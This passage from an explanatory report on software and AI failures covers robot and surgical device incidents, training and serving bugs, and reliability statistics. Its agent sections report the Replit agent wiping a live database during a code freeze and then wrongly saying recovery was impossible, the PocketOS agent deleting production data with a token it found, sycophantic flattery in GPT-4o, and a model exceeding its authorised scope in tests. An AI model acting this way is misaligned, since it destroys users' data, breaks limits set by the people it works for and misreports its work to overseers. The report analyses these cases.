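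Engineers can instead program the robot to kneel or sit before the power goes off. This works if the legs, sensors and balancing software all work, but one of them may have caused the emergency, and the stop would then depend on the part that failed. A fenced arm's emergency stop avoids this problem because it can cut the power without relying on the program that moves the arm. Designers can also give the robot a wheeled base wide enough to keep it upright without power, or keep people further away than the robot is tall.

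ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in force, makers can follow the general duty to assess risks, but they have no agreed test for whether these robots stop safely.

Published injury counts contain almost no information about humanoids because the most recent one ends in 2022. One of the few detailed public allegations comes from Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, who sued the company in November 2025. CNBC reported that, according to his complaint, he had warned managers that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The case is not evidence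 that a robot injured anyone.

Viral videos of humanoid robots thrashing about are even weaker evidence, because a short clip rarely shows which software was running, whether someone was controlling the robot remotely, or whether anyone was hurt.

Engineers can read the programmed path of an ordinary robot arm and put the fence beyond its reach. A robot that learns its movements from examples has no such path to read, so engineers can mark out the space only by the robot's greatest reach and speed, or by limits that a separate device enforces.

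### Surgical robots

Stopping the robot is also a problem in surgery, because the patient still needs the rest of the operation. In the most common system, the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. Designers therefore cannot protect the patient by keeping the space around the robot empty.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman, Leveson and colleagues (2016) used software to sort reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about robotic surgery, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Another 8,061, or 75.9 per cent, were classed as device malfunctions without a reported injury or death. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review published in July 2026, still calls the study the most comprehensive source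 on the subject.

The table gives the main kinds of malfunction. Some reports fall into more than one group.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
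| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 | 18 | 0 |

The two largest groups mostly concern worn or broken hardware. Either a software fault or a damaged cable could cause an unintended movement, and the group that covers these movements also includes instruments that did not respond at all. This group makes up 10.1 per cent of the reports, although the paper's abstract gives 8.6 per cent. In a later study of hip replacement robots, *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), hardware failures during the operation also made up most of the events reported from 2017 to 2021 (304 of 546).

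A surgical robot makes a safety stop and reports a system error when it detects a problem that it cannot correct. The team must then restart it or finish without it. Of the 536 reports of these errors, 330 describe a change to another surgical method and 133 describe a postponed operation. In one case, a part failed and the robot did not recover. The surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of changing method. The operation took a very long time, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues name the broken part, the training and possibly the surgeon's decision as contributing causes.

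Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States during the period, an estimate partly measured from graphs in the manufacturer's presentations to investors. The number of reports equals about 0.6 per cent of these operations, but the true rate of problems is unknown because nobody knows how many went unreported. Individual hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in an average of 3 per cent of operations, more than six times the rate in the FDA's reports.

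The reports cannot prove causes either. Of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the reporters attributed half to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7 per cent to mistakes by staff. For almost a third, they gave no usable explanation. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98 per cent of all the reports, so companies that stood to lose if their products were blamed often supplied the account of what went wrong.

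### Surgical navigation with added AI

A surgical navigation system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient but does not move the instruments. A wrong position on the screen can lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place. The American company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to its TruDi system for sinus surgery. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

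A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared reports to the FDA before and after the change. In the three years or so before the change, the FDA received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. From late 2021 to November 2025, it received at least 100 reports, with at least ten people injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

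Both stroke patients are suing. One complaint alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the claims. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

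Integra is right that the reports do not establish a cause. Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports could have risen sharply while the rate per operation hardly changed.

Integra's defence of the system as a whole is less convincing, because a recall confirms that TruDi could show a wrong position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) reports that one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The notice warned of leaking brain fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA attributed the fault to a "software design change", so it was probably a regression. The record does not mention AI, and it does not explain the two strokes, because both patients were having balloon treatment and the recall concerned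 curettes.

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products with AI. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled parts of the fetus wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that some of the other incidents came from the way data appeared on screen, and that no patient was harmed.

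## AI models and agents that do the wrong task

Acclarent's TruDi combined a learned model with ordinary software, as every AI product does. A learned model is a large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model's outputs score well. People write the training program, the software that runs the finished model and, in an AI agent, the software that connects the model to its tools. They can make the same mistakes in this code as in the software for a calculator or a rocket. But a learned model can also fail when all of this code is correct, because nobody writes out what the model should do in each case.

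### Ordinary bugs around a learned model

In 2019 a reversed sign made a language model learn to write the kind of text people had rated worst. OpenAI was training GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue a passage in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and the training program turned their choices into a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. A penalty lowered the reward when the model's wording moved too far from natural language.

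OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that raters scored poorly. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), it did this no matter how innocuous the opening passage was.

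A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, an obvious sign of a bug, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty. These invented figures show the difference. Training favours the highest-scoring continuation.

| Continuation | Rating | Penalty | Intended score (rating − penalty) | Whole score reversed | Only the rating reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
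| Obscene and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20 | −20 | **20** | −20 |

The last column matches what OpenAI saw. This would happen if the bug reversed the penalty twice, once on its own and once as part of the whole score, so the penalty still worked normally.

This was an execution error because the program did the opposite of what its designers meant. The researchers were asleep while it ran and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that anyone rating the samples should be able to halt training, just as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

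Other training bugs are harder to see. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. The program should have applied a separate correction to each token (a word or part of a word), but it applied the average for the whole passage. If the corrections for four tokens should have been 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, each token got 1. The loss, which developers watch to check that training is working, still fell normally. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification of the DeepSeek-V3 model.

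Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed this fault. That may be true, but a programmer could have found it before training by running the correction on four made-up numbers and checking the result by hand. Comparing code with its specification still works for the software around a learned model, though not for the model itself.

Bugs can also affect a finished model while people are using it. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's model Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three bugs in the software that runs Claude.

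From 5 August, that software sent some requests for one version, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of the version's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic shared work between servers increased the proportion, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

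An error in a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 independent requests has about a 30 per cent chance that at least one is misrouted. In practice the requests weren't independent, because once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's follow-up messages too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

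A wrong setting introduced on 25 August sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic removed the setting on 2 September.

The hardest bug to diagnose began with a rounding problem, like the Patriot's clock. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one of the likelier ones. Some parts of the program calculated in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could disagree about which token was likeliest. Suppose the two best tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. In the 16-bit format both become about 0.4004. If another part of the program then keeps only tokens that score at least 0.4012, it throws away the best one. (The figures are invented.)

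In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and added a workaround. Its engineers fixed the rounding in August 2025 and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate compiler bug. This bug sometimes made a fast method of finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Prokop found no compiler faults among her 55 aerospace incidents, so a programmer could reasonably have checked for other causes first.

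Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the fault from any test that checks only the final answer. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account, including its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. The account is still fairly credible, because it gives dates and rates and describes how one of Anthropic's repairs exposed another fault.

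A mistake in the software around an AI model can also interrupt a service. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change made on 9 July 2025 to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work. The group also managed some live services, so errors in ChatGPT's search rose sharply for about 35 minutes.

### Failure with no faulty line of code

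Developers specify a learned model's task indirectly. They choose the objective that training is meant to increase, the examples the model learns from, and the prompt (the instructions given to the model when it is in use). If these describe a different task from the one intended, the developers have made a scope error, and the model will do the wrong task even if the code is correct.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, using raters who were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The raters wanted to work fast and copied sentences were quick to check, so the model learned to copy text that raters could approve quickly instead of learning to summarise. Only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in its summaries were new, compared with 96.7 per cent in summaries written by people. Copying did improve accuracy. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied summaries accurate, compared with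 6 of 30 summaries before this training.

A similar mistake reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

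In an invented example, the main training signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 5 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. Averaging the two signals favours the flattering answer, 7 to 6.5, even though both signals measure something real and the program calculates the average correctly.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and it went ahead with the release, finishing on 25 April. It began restoring the earlier version three days later and has since called the release the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to like flattery, and this preference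 had probably helped to distort the training.

A reward can also affect a model's behaviour beyond the conditions in which developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2 per cent of the training datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy answers therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other answers.

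OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Developers then reused some of the models' answers as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI never offered the public the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins more often than the version before it. These mentions were harmless, and people noticed them because they were odd. A habit of giving slightly overconfident medical advice could spread in the same way and would be much harder to spot.

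Instructions in a prompt can also make a model do the wrong task. Ezell and colleagues describe a change in May 2025 to the standing instructions of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The new instructions specified how Grok should respond on one political topic, and Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Somebody made that change deliberately, so at most the spread to other conversations was accidental. In a clearer case of an accident, Anthropic found in April 2026 that some complaints about Claude were due to an instruction to be less wordy, which had also made Claude worse at programming.

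### How an agent destroys data

When a chatbot does the wrong task, the user gets a bad answer and may be able to ignore it, but an agent may have finished the wrong task before the user reads anything.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the American company Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

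The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to handle reservations, take payments and track vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April.

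The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that programmers use for testing. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume, in PocketOS's account with the hosting company Railway, contained the live data. The agent used an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, shows that the deletion took a single request.

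| Stage | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Help build an application | Carry out a routine task in staging |
| Limit | Change nothing during the freeze | Stay within staging, as the company assumed |
| Permission | The agent could alter the live database | The token also worked on live data |
| Command | Wiped the live database | Deleted the volume along with its backups |
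| Report afterwards | Said, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data | Gave a written "confession" |

Lemkin had stated his limit only in conversation. A language model chooses its next action by processing all the text it has received, and an instruction is one part of that text. A recent error message may influence the choice more than a rule from hours earlier. In long sessions, the software around the model may also shorten or drop older text. Nothing published about Replit shows whether either of these happened. An interlock on the database would have blocked the command regardless of how the agent interpreted the instruction.

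The mistake in the PocketOS case did far more damage than the loss of test data you would expect from accidentally deleting a test volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains why. The token had broad permissions across environments, Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the original data.

The deletion was also immediate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but applied no delay when a program sent the same command. Railway had built the delay to protect people from misclicks, and had apparently assumed that a program would send such a command only if someone had thought about it first. That assumption was reasonable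 when programmers wrote each command into a script, but much less so once agents began composing commands themselves. Railway now delays both kinds of deletion.

An agent's report can add to the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost data that he could have recovered in minutes. A language model can make a convincing claim about whether a database is recoverable without having tried to recover it, and readers cannot tell from the wording whether it tried.

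The confession that Crane's agent wrote is poor evidence about the cause. The model generated it after the event from the record of the conversation, in reply to a question from an angry customer. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot. The commands in Railway's logs are much better evidence of what happened, though they don't show why.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, so the lasting loss was probably much smaller than the first accounts suggested. But the outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS had to start rebuilding its records by hand. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary.

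### The model's error and the operator's permissions

The PocketOS deletion had at least two causes. The model chose to delete a volume without finding out what was on it, which would be a serious mistake for a human programmer too. People had also set up the system so that this one mistake could delete both the live data and the backups. Either a more careful model or an access token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss.

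Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. This doesn't quite fit The Verge's account, in which the agent found the token by itself and PocketOS had not realised how much the token allowed. If The Verge is right, PocketOS unintentionally let the agent delete live data by leaving the token where the agent could read it, and Railway had made it hard to see what the token allowed. Both companies contributed to this, but Railway had the better chance to prevent it because it designed the tokens and knew what they could do.

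The model's maker can make harmful errors rarer, while the people who set permissions can limit the harm each error does. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 tasks, and that 50,000 companies each give it one task a day. There will be about five wrong deletions a day. A model that is ten times as careful reduces this to one every two days, but each may still destroy a business. If the agent's access tokens work only in staging, there are still five wrong deletions a day, but the usual harm is a lost afternoon of work.

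Some tasks can't be done with narrow permissions. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. An agent can't repair a computer without permission to alter the system, so for such tasks the operator depends more on the model's judgement, or on being able to undo what it does.

### What researchers found in agents' faults

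In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 fault records, made up of closed problem reports and accepted code changes, from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. One fault can produce both kinds of record, so there were probably fewer separate faults. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to filter out records that did not concern bugs. It correctly classified 83 per cent of 68 records that people had labelled.

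The researchers then drew a random sample of 385 faults, with each type of project represented in proportion, and analysed them by hand. The sample included 234 faults from frameworks, the toolkits that programmers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. They sorted the faults into 34 types in four groups, though the published counts for the groups add up to 370, not 385.

| Group | Faults | Example |
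|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An update to another program stops the agent working |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent fails to stop when it should |
| Context and memory | 67 | The program misreads the format of its input |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent sends a request that a tool cannot accept |

The largest category, with 72 faults, concerned the other software that an agent needs to run. The most common root cause, at 28 per cent, was a mismatch in the structure of data. For instance, a language model might supply a date as "3 May" when the next program accepts only "2026-05-03". Lutz found something similar on spacecraft, where many faults arose at the interfaces between parts.

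In one of the faults, a database tool called MindsDB failed to pass on errors that occurred during a deletion. An agent using such a tool could tell its user that a failed deletion had succeeded, and the model would not be to blame.

These counts can miss cases in which an agent misunderstood its task. Shah and colleagues studied closed problem reports and repairs to code or documentation, and they excluded problems that nobody could reproduce. If an agent misjudges an instruction once but all the code is correct, there is no such repair to count. If Railway had been one of the projects studied, the PocketOS deletion might have appeared in the data as a change to Railway's software, but probably not as an error by the model. When the researchers asked 145 developers about their list of faults, 83.8 per cent of respondents said that it covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more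 on mistakes of meaning and on coordination between agents.

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that can include such mistakes. They adapted it from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation, and it divides causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the training method, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
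- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as an unclear request, a misleading web page or access to more tools than the task needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come last in the chain and usually have causes of the other two kinds.

In the PocketOS case, the broad token was a contextual factor, and deleting the volume without checking it was a cognitive error. There may also have been a system factor, such as training that rewarded the model for clearing obstacles quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show one. Investigators would need the agent's activity log, including any reasoning it wrote before the deletion, and details of the model and its tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Incident databases rarely contain it, because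 companies report voluntarily and the records may be sensitive.

### An experiment with unsafe and impossible tasks

*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani et al., 2025) tested whether agents generally carry on when they should stop, which a few dramatic cases cannot show. The study gave nine AI models control of a simulated desktop computer and set them 90 tasks. In some tasks, the context made an innocent-looking request harmful. Others left out information, so the agent had to guess or ask. The rest had contradictory or impossible goals.

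An agent passed if it noticed the problem and did not simply continue. Another language model judged the results and agreed with human judges 93.75 per cent of the time. On average, the agents, which used models including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, pursued the goal blindly in 80.8 per cent of cases. Extra instructions to consider safety and context lowered the rate but left a substantial risk.

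The 80.8 per cent result is good evidence that the agents of 2025 did not reliably stop to ask. Some concentrated on how to carry out a request without considering whether they should. Others wrote down a concern and then acted against it, or justified a harmful action by saying the user had asked for it. The researchers designed every task to contain a trap, so the figure is not the rate at which agents go wrong in ordinary use, and the newest models might do better or worse.

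Testing agents can cause accidents. In 2026, misconfigured tests led agents to act on the systems of real organisations. That September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

### Where accident ends and misalignment begins

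The phrase "exactly as programmed", which Grey and Segerie apply to misaligned systems, also fits accidents such as the loss of Ariane 501. The GPT-2 sign error was plainly an accident, since a programmer's slip caused it, but the resulting model was also misaligned because it consistently pursued the opposite of what its makers wanted.

Whether a finished agent broke a limit by accident depends on whether it had registered that limit. The PocketOS agent may have treated the volume as part of staging, in which case the deletion was an accident caused by a factual error. Replit's agent is harder to classify because Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Its changes were accidental if that instruction had dropped out of the text the model was processing, but much closer to misalignment if the model had taken the instruction into account and overridden it.

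Investigators can read what the agent wrote before it acted, and they can also recreate the situation and run it many times. If the agent obeys a limit when it is repeated immediately before the risky step, the original instruction probably got lost. If the agent restates the limit correctly and then breaks it or looks for a way around it, a lost instruction cannot explain the failure. Some agents in the experiment by Shayegani and colleagues were an intermediate case, because they recorded a concern but carried on, and showed no sign of having a goal of their own.

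The repair depends on whether the model made a mistake or worked around limits it had correctly identified. After a mistake, engineers can correct the sign or restrict the token's permissions and expect that particular harm to stop. A model that works around its limits may find another route when engineers close the first. It is unclear from the public reports on GPT-6.1 Astra whether the model misread its authorised scope or read it correctly and exceeded it. Clearer instructions might be enough if it misread the scope, but otherwise OpenAI would have to change the model.

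## How often harm occurs, and what testing can prove

To estimate how often software faults hurt people, a researcher needs to know how many injuries the faults caused and how much people used the software. Public records of injuries are incomplete and seldom include how much the software was used. Testers can measure use exactly because they decide how long to run a machine, but the failures that matter most are so rare that a test of practical length will probably not include one.

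### What the public records count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, some of them from members of the public. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents, according to an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

Such a total depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has happened. They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The fault that made Waymo's cars pass school buses in autumn 2025 could count as one incident, as 12 (Waymo linked 12 citations to it), or as none, since nobody was hurt.

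Medical device recalls are more useful for studying programming mistakes because the FDA records a cause. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* cites studies that traced about 8 per cent of device recalls to software, and reports that from 1990 to 2000, manufacturers recalled 200,000 pacemakers and defibrillators because of software faults. These figures are old, and the share may well be higher now that people control insulin pumps from their phones.

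Car makers file recalls with NHTSA, and the headline figure is the number of vehicles that may have the fault.

| Record | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, March 2026 | 1,366 incidents | Alleged harm and near misses, including misuse |
| Volvo brake recall, June 2025 | 11,469 vehicles | Cars that may have the faulty software |
| Omnipod recall, September 2025 | 174,013 units | Products with the faulty app; no figure for injuries |
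| Waymo closed-lane recall, November 2026 | 4,488 vehicles | Cars with the software; 11 incidents, no collisions |

### Why a count is not a rate

The insulin app in the table sometimes entered a digit twice. Nobody has published the number of doses that people entered on the faulty versions, so researchers can't calculate how often this hurt someone. The reports on the TruDi surgical navigation system also lack a count of how often the system was used.

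Even a company that measures use may choose an unhelpful unit. Using state data, Hubbard reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can still hit pedestrians, but they have no passengers to injure, so dividing passengers' injuries by all miles would make the cars look almost twice as safe for passengers as they are.

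According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the FDA recorded 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from medical device failures in the 20 years before 2005, but it is unclear how many involved software. Perhaps only 1 in 40 device failures was reported. Hospitals are probably much more likely to report a death than a device that merely stopped working, so multiplying the recorded deaths by 40 would probably overstate the true number.

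Companies that run AI services can miss failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. If a failure affects many users only slightly, perhaps none of them will report it.

Many AI incident counts are based on news reports. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 articles from three large collections, all of which draw on news media. Journalists prefer events that are dramatic and easy to explain. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars injure 100 people and wrong doses injure 10,000. If the press covers half of the car injuries but only 1 in 1,000 of the wrong doses, a database will contain 50 car injuries and 10 wrong doses. A ranking based on those entries would wrongly place driverless cars above wrong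 doses as a source of injury.

The total can also change with how a researcher treats disputed causes. Counting every alleged software failure in Toyota's cars will include cases in which drivers pressed the wrong pedal, while counting only confirmed electronic faults will give a total of zero.

Recall totals also don't measure harm directly, because a company may file a recall before anyone is hurt. A company that reports a fault it found in its own tests can add thousands of vehicles to the total, while one that hides a worse fault adds none. A rise in software recalls can therefore mean that programs are getting worse, that machines contain more software, or that companies and regulators are acting sooner.

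### What a run of successful tests can prove

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After such a run, a statistician can ask how large *p* would have to be for the run to have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 in 1,000. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. The machine's true failure probability may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that.

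Stronger claims need more tests. According to *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, a tester needs about 5,000 tests without a failure to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence. If testing has already revealed 10 bugs, that rises to closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. Finding bugs is evidence that there are more to find, although programmers often feel that each one they find leaves fewer behind.

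For a machine that runs continuously, testing can be measured in hours of operation instead of the number of tests. Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at exactly that rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, any of which could fail.

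| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The table applies only if the tests resemble real use. Three billion hours of testing with operators who typed slowly would not have exposed the data-entry fault in the Therac-25. The last column also does not account for faults that depend on how long a system has been running. Running 1,000 Patriot batteries for three hours each provides 3,000 hours of testing, but no clock gets near 20 hours.

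### Attempts to get round the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether cleverer methods could avoid these very long test times. Their target was even stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear, and one failure would give only a poor estimate of the rate.

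One possible shortcut is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 in the first measurement to 0.0008 in the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take an expected 340,000 years.

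Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the frequent bugs first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

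Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Testers could then check each version to a modest standard and calculate how reliable the three are together.

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programmers who never speak to each other tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

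A team could hope that its own versions are more independent, but Butler and Finelli show that testing could not confirm this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. The team could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. If it then assumed independence, it would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

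Littlewood and Strigini put the whole problem in terms of what a person should believe. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If an observer knows nothing about a program before testing it, 1,000 hours without a failure give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a million more. This is an extreme case, because most engineers know something about a program before they test it. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer can expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they essentially believed this before the test.

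Complex software can still be reliable. For a long time, American telephone switches running complex programs reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people can confirm such a record only after relying on the system for years.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

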